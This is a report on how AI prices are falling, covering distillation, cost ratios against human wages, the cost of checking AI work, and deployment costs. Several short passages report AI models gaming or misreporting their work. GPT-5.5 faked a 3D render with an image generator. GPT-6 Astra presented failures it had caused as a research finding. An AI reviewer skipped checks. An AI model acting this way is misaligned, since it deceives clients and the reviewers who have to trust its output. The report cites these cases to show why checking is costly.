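The smaller model takes 10²⁴ more operations to train than the balanced one, but saves about 64 billion operations on every token it processes. If training and inference operations cost the same, the savings cover the extra training cost after about 16 trillion tokens. Xiao and colleagues note that inference costs had already overtaken training costs, which makes this trade attractive to a developer with many users.

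In the last two rows, the developer pursues a higher score, and each task takes more computation. The price of the old score doesn't fall until someone sells a smaller model that can reach it. Training can even become more efficient while longer reasoning raises the price per task. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, but at a substantially higher inference cost. The newer model may cost more for a task that the older one could already do.

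## Accounting for distillation into smaller models

Distillation, in which a cheaper "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, also lowers the price of a task. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading developers routinely distill their own models to offer customers smaller, cheaper versions. Some of the models that set the fixed-level price therefore exist only because someone first paid for a much more expensive one.

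### How a student learns from a teacher

The basic process has four steps:

1. The developer gathers a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, often writing out its reasoning as well.
3. The developer throws out poor answers, for example those that don't match a known solution.
4. The developer trains the student to give the same output for the same prompt.

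The original version of the method, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google described in 2015, uses more than the teacher's final output. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The student learns to reproduce all of these probabilities by minimizing

loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to token *i* and qᵢ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to one token, 30% to a second and 10% to a third. The student then learns from a single example that the second token is a reasonable alternative.

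A student that trains on sampled text is given only the token the teacher produced, so its loss is −ln q for that token. Over many samples the average loss is the same, because the teacher produces the first token 60% of the time. But each example contains less information, so the student needs more examples.

Training on full probabilities normally requires the teacher's weights, so the developer must own the teacher or use an open-weight one, while training on sampled text requires only a paid account. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that "distillation" strictly means the first method, but people now use the word for both.

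### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, along with smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. Epoch AI lists the scores of four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
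| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much computation a student saves depends heavily on the test. The 7B student reaches 90% on MATH with about a fifth of R1's active parameters. Only the 32B student reaches 60% on GPQA Diamond, and it does almost as much arithmetic per token as R1. It still needs far less memory, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters in total.

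The result can also depend on who ran the test. In Epoch AI's data on small models, the 14B student scores 48% on GPQA Diamond, 11 points lower than in the table above, so it would pass a 50% standard only with the table's score. The same data show the benefit of distillation at a fixed size. The 32B student scores 62%, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 32B. The student's tokens should cost about the same to produce, but it uses more of them per task because it writes out its reasoning.

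Making the students took very little computation. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. By the usual approximations, R1 used about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to write them, and training the 32B student on them took about 8 × 10²⁰. The total is under 0.03% of the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for training R1, though it excludes Alibaba's earlier training of Qwen2.5. A footnote in the same article says that DeepSeek trained the students on R1's full probabilities, but the 800,000 written examples suggest that it used sampled text.

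Distillation saves less computation when the student must keep a broad range of abilities. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the reduction is then several-fold. One piece of evidence is that people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model plausibly has several times fewer parameters. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's article, would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth.

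In 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5 and mini and nano versions twelve days later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI gives the full model 156.1, the mini 148.7 and the nano 146.2. The mini is close to GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship seven months earlier, which scores 150.0, although each score is uncertain by several points. GPT-5.6 Luna may well be distilled from a larger model too, but its low price doesn't prove it.

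### Why the price can drop suddenly

The price of a capability level can drop abruptly when a developer releases a student model. Suppose a new model reaches a level in January at $1 per task, and in April its developer releases a student that does the same task for 10 cents. The price stays flat for three months and then drops tenfold in a day. An analyst would calculate a 10,000-fold annual decline from the January and April prices, but no decline from the April and July prices.

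Distillation may partly explain why prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score. In Zhang and colleagues' data, sellers rarely cut the prices of existing models, and the decline came from new ones. This fits distillation better than the early premium that Roodman and Bye suggest, because if that premium were the main cause, sellers should often cut the prices of existing models. However, new models can be cheaper for other reasons, including a competitor's lower markup.

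Distillation also makes the price of an older level of capability depend partly on earlier progress at the frontier. If the best models stopped improving, developers could keep distilling them into better student models for a while, but the gains would shrink as the students' performance approached that of their teachers.

The price of a student model need not include the cost of its teacher. Suppose a company spends $500 million on a teacher, and its student performs 10 billion tasks at 0.2 cents each. Spreading the teacher's full cost over those tasks would add 5 cents to each, making the price 26 times as high. But the company may recover that money from the teacher's customers instead, or never recover it. A rival that trains a student on text sampled from the teacher pays only for the tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost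 $200,000.

Forecasters have to account for distillation because the next capability level will need a new teacher model, and the student model's price doesn't indicate how much that teacher will cost.

### How far cheaper models trail the frontier

The lag between closed and open-weight models helps determine when competition on price begins. Most estimates come from Epoch AI, including several collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Others come from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, and from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

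| Comparison | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models | Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) and GPT-5.4 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Open-weight and closed models | 9 public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Open-weight and closed models | 8 private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
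| Open-weight and closed models | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Models that fit on one gaming chip and the best models of any kind | Four general measures, August 2025 | 6–12 months | Epoch AI |

The last row is the oldest estimate and may no longer hold. It refers to chips like Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 at the time. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, for example, can run on such a chip and scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The chip's price works out to about 10 cents an hour over three years of continuous use, before electricity. Price series leave out the option of running a model on one's own chip because nobody sells it by the token.

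Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag has widened slightly since October 2025, and the LessWrong analysis finds that it was smallest around the release of R1. But it is still short enough to make a lead hard to profit from, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). A developer has only a few months to recover the cost of a teacher model before others offer similar performance.

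The LessWrong analysis sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several in September 2024 and R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, probably because developers of open-weight models let test questions into their training data or tune their models to public tests.

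If a price falls 13-fold a year, it falls 2.4-fold over that difference of about four months, so an analyst who relies on public scores might put the price of a level at less than half its true value. The measured yearly rate is still correct if the difference stays constant, but it is too fast if the difference grows.

Part of the difference may come from how the models were tested. Some testers keep their questions private by running open-weight models through outside hosts, whose technical faults can lower the scores. Closed models may also have had an advantage on these private tests, because OpenAI had access to FrontierMath and testers sent ARC-AGI questions to closed models through their developers' servers.

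### Students on unfamiliar tasks

A lag between open-weight and closed models is only indirect evidence about distillation, since some closed models are themselves distilled and open-weight models learn from much more than a teacher's output. Within the R1 family, the performance lost in distillation depends on the subject. The distilled 7B model keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH but, after correction for guessing, only about half of R1's score on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall.

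Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks at a slightly lower cost. But K3 was far behind them in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and it also lagged in mathematics.

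The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the cybersecurity gap. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so a student model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of it to learn from. The institute tested the American models with those safeguards off. Distillation doesn't explain the gap in mathematics this way, because the safeguards don't block mathematics. Moonshot may also have put less effort into both subjects.

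There is also evidence that abilities carry over to new subjects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites the company's own research finding that distilling a frontier model can help a student achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity, even when the training examples contain little about them. Anthropic has an interest in showing that distillation is dangerous, but the result is plausible because reasoning skills apply to many subjects. It also doesn't conflict with the other evidence, since a student can improve at unfamiliar tasks and still fall well short of its teacher.

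The fixed-level price therefore probably overstates how fast the price of general work falls, though nobody has established by how much. An analyst could check by giving the teacher and student models new problems. Suppose both score 75% on a public test, the teacher at $1 per task and the student at 10 cents. On the new problems, the teacher scores 70% and the student 60%, and the cheapest system that matches the teacher's 70% costs 30 cents per task. The price then fell 3.3-fold on the new problems, compared with tenfold on the public test.

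### The dispute over unauthorized distillation

Developers object when rivals distill their models without permission. In February 2026 Google complained of attempts to copy its Gemini model, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to Computer Weekly. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven labs based in China. It attributed the most exchanges to Alibaba, over 151 million between May and July.

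After K3's release, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By September 30, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

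China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations over K3 baseless and a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, in translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University). After several US agencies issued an advisory in September, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in Chinese state media.

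Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some independent researchers also doubted the claims, citing a lack of evidence and K3's technical innovations. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes an engineer who considers the concerns overblown, and notes that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from an earlier Kimi model to train its own. Computer Weekly points out that Google and Anthropic themselves face accusations of taking their training data.

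Anthropic's later disclosures are much more specific than the claims about K3, but they don't confirm that Moonshot distilled Fable, because they describe campaigns aimed mainly at Opus, a less capable line of models. The ministry's argument that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be copies is also weak, because distillation can be quick. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

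Price forecasts depend on how much distillation contributed to the cheap models. The disclosures don't measure this, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. The article's guess is that for a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power, distillation narrows the gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

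Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some requests from coding tools. A tester whose requests were forwarded could have recorded Claude's score next to a much cheaper model's price. Running the published weights on independent hardware avoids this problem. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a model for free partly to collect conversations for distillation, which is another reason to leave free offers out of a price series.

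Future restrictions on access could show how much the price decline depends on distillation. Epoch AI notes that developers could reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its restricted Mythos models. If open-weight models fall further behind only on the abilities that developers withhold, distillation was probably an important reason why open-weight models were so cheap.

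## Comparing the machine price with a human wage

The cost ratio shows whether a machine is cheaper than a person. It is the price of having a machine do a task divided by the cost of having a person do it. If a model costs $3.60 for work that takes a software engineer an hour at $120, the cost ratio is 3%. A falling price alone doesn't show which is cheaper, because after a tenfold cut a model may still cost more than the worker it would replace, or it may have been far cheaper even before the cut.

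### The break-even condition

That $3.60 pays for a single attempt, which may fail, and somebody has to find out whether it did. A buyer who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds pays the cost-of-pass with checking included, (C + V)/R, where *C* is the price of an attempt, *V* the cost of a check and *R* the chance of success. If a person costs *H*, the machine is the cheaper choice when

(C + V)/R < H.

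Suppose half of the $3.60 attempts succeed, and an engineer spends 15 minutes, at a cost of $30, checking each one. The expected cost per success is (3.60 + 30)/0.5, or $67.20, so the cost ratio is 56% instead of 3%. A year later, an equally good model sells for a thirteenth of the price, in line with the average decline that Roodman and Bye report. This 92% fall in price lowers the expected cost by 10%, to $60.55.

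| Case | Price per attempt | Cost of a check | Chance of success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3.60 | $30 | 50% | $67.20 |
| Model 13 times cheaper | $0.28 | $30 | 50% | $60.55 |
| Free model | $0 | $30 | 50% | $60.00 |
| Checking twice as fast | $3.60 | $15 | 50% | $37.20 |
| More reliable model | $3.60 | $30 | 90% | $37.33 |

Price cuts matter much more where checking is cheap. If automatic tests check the code at no cost, the same 13-fold cut lowers the expected cost by the full 92%, from $7.20 to 55 cents.

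Many buyers would try the machine once and, if it failed, give the task to a person. Their expected cost is C + V + (1 − R)H, or $93.60 at the starting point. This is less than H when C + V < R × H, which is the same condition as before. The number of attempts changes how much a buyer saves but not whether the machine is worth trying. Retrying saves more only if the attempts are independent.

The condition also means that a model is worth trying only if its success rate is at least (C + V)/H. This minimum is 28% in the example, and the 13-fold price cut lowers it only to 25%.

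### What checking costs in practice

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, measures most of these quantities. Its tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations and include preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. Other professionals compared the models' work with an expert's without being told which was which. On the 220 public tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing a model's work took an average of 109 minutes and cost $86.

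The table shows how many times cheaper each model was than the expert. A figure below 1 means using the model cost more.

| Model | Work rated better than the expert's | Model's price alone | One attempt, then the expert | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

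GPT-4o was the worst buy despite having the lowest price. Even if a model is free, reviewing its work saves money only when it succeeds more than 24% of the time (86/361), and GPT-4o's success rate was half that. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, and a model with the same success rate at a thirteenth of that price would lower the expected cost of finished work by less than 1%.

These estimates probably overstate the models' cost. The reviewers were ranking two or more pieces of work on a task they hadn't set, which should take longer than checking something they had asked for. The standard was also strict, because work can be usable without being better than an expert's. Other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing submissions bad or catastrophic. If the rest were usable, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82%, and finished work would cost about $105, or 3.4 times less than the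 expert's. But the calculation leaves out the damage from serious mistakes, and about 3% of the losing submissions were catastrophic.

Review time also limits how much a better model can save. According to *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), GPT-5 could make GDPval work at most 3.6 times faster and about 4.2 times cheaper, even if all of its output were acceptable. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but that comparison leaves out review.

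A sensible reviewer would spend less time checking a more reliable model's work, but the time falls slowly. Lijo treats checking as a search in which finding an existing error takes five minutes on average. While checking remains worthwhile, a tenfold drop in the model's error rate saves about 11.5 minutes per task. If a missed error takes ten hours to fix, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To establish with 95% confidence that a model is this reliable, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

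Reviewers also miss errors, and the break-even formula doesn't include the damage these cause. In another of Lijo's examples, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. It saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

A machine could do the checking, in which case *V* would fall along with token prices. Lijo tested an AI reviewer on short briefs, each with nine figures taken from company filings. When he told it that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The low price of machine checking may therefore partly reflect skipped checks.

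Timing people who use AI would give better estimates than multiplying averages. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes how to do this with the public GDPval tasks. One expert works alone and another works with AI, and the time recorded for the second includes prompting, monitoring, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

### Is frontier work getting more expensive relative to people?

The models that set records often use far more computation than their predecessors, so their cost ratio could be rising even as older capabilities get cheaper. Ord raised this possibility in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used METR's measure of a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. If running a model with a two-hour horizon on a two-hour task costs $20, Ord puts the model's hourly cost at $10.

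METR published a chart of how several models' time horizons grew with the money spent per task. Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost across it and found the cheapest line that each model's curve touched. He called that point of contact the model's "sweet spot". Hourly costs at these points ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer.

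The models cost much more per hour on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend. He also noted that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated some of OpenAI's prices from those of o1, an older and apparently more expensive model.

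A critic replied in 2026 with costs calculated from METR's data on individual runs. For each model, the critic took successful runs on tasks close to the model's time horizon and divided each run's cost by the human cost of the same task. For recent frontier models the median ratio was about 3%, and it showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The two results differ mainly because METR's chart shows spending limits per task, and models finish most tasks for much less. The limit has to cover the longest tasks the model can solve, since those successes help raise its measured horizon. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a limit above $10. In effect, Ord divided the cost of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. The critic calculates that this overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64,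 depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it can also create a false trend.

The critic's method is also biased, because it counts only successful runs, while a buyer pays for failed ones too. If half the runs fail and the failures cost as much as the successes, a 3% cost ratio becomes 6%. If failures cost three times as much, it becomes 12%. Successful runs may also come from tasks that happened to be cheap. When the critic included failed runs, the ratios rose for o1 and o3 but still showed no upward trend.

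A second test in the reply largely avoids this problem. The critic limited spending to a fraction of the human cost of each task and counted any run that exceeded the limit as a failure. Even with a limit of 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months. A buyer who stops every run at that limit and succeeds half the time pays at most 1/16 of the human cost per success, or about 6%, including the cost of failed runs.

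On METR's tasks, the critic has the better case about both the level and the trend. The exact figure of 3% is less certain because METR's data don't separate input from output tokens, so the critic assumed equal numbers of each, and because some of the prices came from a reseller that charged more than the developer. Neither side includes the cost of checking the work, because METR scores its tasks as part of the test. The break-even example also starts from a cost ratio of 3%, which checking and failures raise to 56%.

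Even if frontier work starts out more expensive than human work, it might not stay that way. Epoch AI replied to Ord that he looked only at models that were the best available at release, which leaves out how cheap their capabilities later became. If o3's $350 an hour was correct and prices fell five- to tenfold a year, the same work would cost less than a $120-an-hour engineer in six to eight months. Every further tenfold increase in the starting price would add 12 to 17 months. Ord's growing delay is therefore possible only if the ratio of machine to human cost at launch keeps rising. Epoch AI adds that the price decline may slow, because models below a certain size probably can't work well as agents.

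Ord's concern also rests on how reinforcement learning improves models. He estimates that developers need about 10,000 times more of this training to get the same improvement as from 100 times more computation at the time of use. He therefore expects them to rely increasingly on computation at the time of use, which costs money with every task. Epoch AI considers this estimate weak because it comes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis, and because training methods have probably improved since.

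More recent prices have moved in both directions. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5 solved 57 of 63 runs for $146, and its successor, Fable 5.1, solved 58 for $75. The cost per solved run fell from $2.56 to $1.29.

Fable 5.2, by contrast, cost an average of $26.54 and took 45 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). That money would buy about 13 minutes of work from an engineer paid $120 an hour. Whether it is a good price depends on how long a person would take to do the same task, which the index doesn't measure. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Their benchmark concentrates on fields where they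 expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and finance, and leaves out others such as government and real estate.

### How fast models improve at a fixed price

Gundlach and colleagues fit two regressions to the same models, one with only the date and one that also includes the cost of running the benchmark. They found that GPQA Diamond scores rose about half as fast at a constant cost, which bears on the same dispute.

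On GPQA Diamond, including the cost lowers the yearly gain among the best-value models from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale. A model that starts at 50% would reach about 79% after a year at the higher rate and 66% at the lower. The drop is smaller on the mock AIME, from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.10 to 0.89, though the margins of error for SWE-bench Verified are wider than the difference between its two estimates.

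This gives Ord some support in science questions but much less in mathematics and in programming, which is closest to METR's tasks. A fixed budget was hardly a constraint in mathematics, where a model that cost $0.10 to run could match a $1 model's performance on the mock AIME from about three months earlier.

The GPQA Diamond result is less clear for the seven models that set records. Adding the price left their yearly gain unchanged at 1.00. Higher spending may have contributed nothing, but seven points are too few to tell, particularly if later models also cost more.

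### The budget above which people are the better buy

A cost ratio works for tasks that someone either completes or doesn't. Many research problems have no such end point, because more money keeps producing improvements. The expenditure horizon, which dates from July 2026, is meant for these problems. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. If the agent stops finding improvements sooner than the person, it achieves more below that budget and the person achieves more above it.

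The researchers who proposed the method tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, participants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human progress, the researchers interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. These took about 140 hours in total and cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model's estimates for all the contributions, adjusted to agree better with the interviews, gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours of work costs $2,400, which the researchers rounded to $2,500.

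Six models then worked alone on the contest's 78th record, from March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of chips for experiments. The researchers reran the results to remove gains due to chance.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, which gives them an expenditure horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a gain of about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only 50% to 60% of those two models' gains, and described most of what the agents tried as fiddling with settings.

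The dollar figures depend heavily on how much human progress costs. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The comparison also somewhat overstates the agents' relative cost, because their costs include chips and the human costs don't. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' spending, and the researchers think a better setup would waste less of it.

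Cheaper tokens would therefore make little difference here. If experiments account for 80% of a $10,000 run, a 13-fold fall in token prices lowers the total by only 18%. Lower prices also wouldn't give the agent better ideas, and the shortage of ideas limits the horizon. Stronger models might have better ideas. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the $3,300 is weak evidence about the best agents now on sale.

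The expenditure horizon also leaves out people who work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth about $540, so a buyer could pay up to that much more for Fable 5 on this task without losing money.

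### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and product designs. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The United Nations University reports an average of 28.9 hours and $632.60 per project. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value at $144,000, or $600 per project.

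These freelancers earned about $22 an hour, compared with about $54 in GDPval and $150 in the speedrun estimate. For the same machine cost to do an hour of human work, the ratio of machine cost to human cost is therefore about seven times as high on the freelance projects as on the speedrun. Cost ratios from different tests aren't comparable without adjusting for wages.

Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* put the average cost of an attempt at $2.34 when the index came out in late 2025, for a cost ratio of about 0.4%. But the best agent, Manus, succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Those successful projects were worth $1,720 in total, or $7.17 for each of the 240 attempts. If Manus cost the average amount to run, a client would have had $4.83 left per attempt to check the work, enough for about 13 minutes at the freelancers' rate.

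Success rates have since risen quickly, and so has the spending that the testers allow. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three models from 2026. Multiplying the success rate by $600 gives the most that a client could spend per attempt, including checking, and still break even:

| Model | Success rate | Break-even spending per attempt | Testers' spending limit |
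|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

A client who spent the full limit on every project would at best break even, before paying for any checking. Actual spending was lower, because the testers set the limits so that most projects would finish within them, but they don't report average spending. The break-even amounts may be too high. Manus's successes were worth about $290 each, less than half the average. If the same is true of Fable 5, its break-even amount drops to about $45.

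A client who can choose projects would do better than these averages. The lowest-paying project in the index paid $9 and the highest-paying $22,500, so a $150 attempt costs far more than the first is worth but little compared with the payment for the second. Success rates didn't fall as projects got longer, so task length is a poor guide to which projects to choose. This is also a reason to be cautious about applying the 3% figure from METR's software tasks to other kinds of work.

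Automated checking doesn't yet solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would. It approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges approved 6.25%. Even if the AI judge approved every acceptable project, about 65% of the work it approved would be unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake the picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge can discover this only by opening the model.

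Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for a human employee on average. An employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise it or start again. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard.

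Even if a model never produces acceptable work by itself, its draft can be worth buying if a person can check and repair it for less than the cost of starting over. Some errors are hard to catch, which makes checking more expensive. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily have missed the mistake.

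Basic chart-making has already passed the test. Hong and colleagues removed it from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

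## Allowing for what slows deployment

A machine that does acceptable work for less than a person still costs money to put in place. Someone has to connect it to the firm's files and software, decide which cases it should handle and show the staff how to work with it. The firm recovers that expense only after enough tasks:

break-even number of tasks = setup cost / saving per task

In the earlier example of a $120 programming task, the machine cost $67.20, including checks and failed attempts, for a saving of $52.80 per task. At that rate, a $100,000 setup pays for itself after about 1,900 tasks. If the model were free, the saving would rise to $60 and the break-even number would drop to about 1,670. Either way, a firm with 500 such tasks a year would need more than three years to recover the setup cost.

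### How setup costs limited automation

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how much work was worth automating with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Earlier studies had mostly asked whether AI could in principle do a task. The researchers added the costs in four steps:

1. They searched a US government database of about 1,000 occupations and found 420 tasks that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for damage.
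2. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate the work has to be.
3. They estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years.
4. They compared this cost with the pay of the people who do the task, for firms of different sizes.

Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming. Automation would have saved money only for tasks making up 23% of that pay, or 0.4% of the total.

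Computing costs had little effect on this result. In the model, a system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, but computing costs only about 40 cents an hour, or $800 for a full-time worker's annual hours. The engineering figures are rough because they come from a single case study of a forecasting system, but they far exceed the computing costs.

The study gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. That work costs $14,400 a year in wages, and the computing to replace it would cost about $240, but the engineering would cost $2.9 million over five years at the study's discount rate. Counting benefits as well as wages, the bakery would save about $95,000 over the same period, so about 30 such bakeries would have to share one system to cover its engineering costs.

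Cheaper computing would not remove this obstacle. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that the share worth automating would rise to 49% if data and computing were free and only a small engineering team were needed. It would rise to 88% at the original costs if one system served every firm in the country.

In their simulations of falling costs, tasks accounting for half of vision pay would be worth automating by 2026 if the whole cost of a system halved every year. If the cost fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, therefore predicts an initial burst of automation followed by a slower phase, because automating the remaining tasks will require new business models or much lower costs.

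### What has changed since 2024

General-purpose models have moved much of the setup cost from the user to the developer. A firm can now send a photograph to a model and pay by the token instead of building its own vision system. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would replace specialized ones, partly because they thought rising training costs would slow progress, but that slowdown has not occurred.

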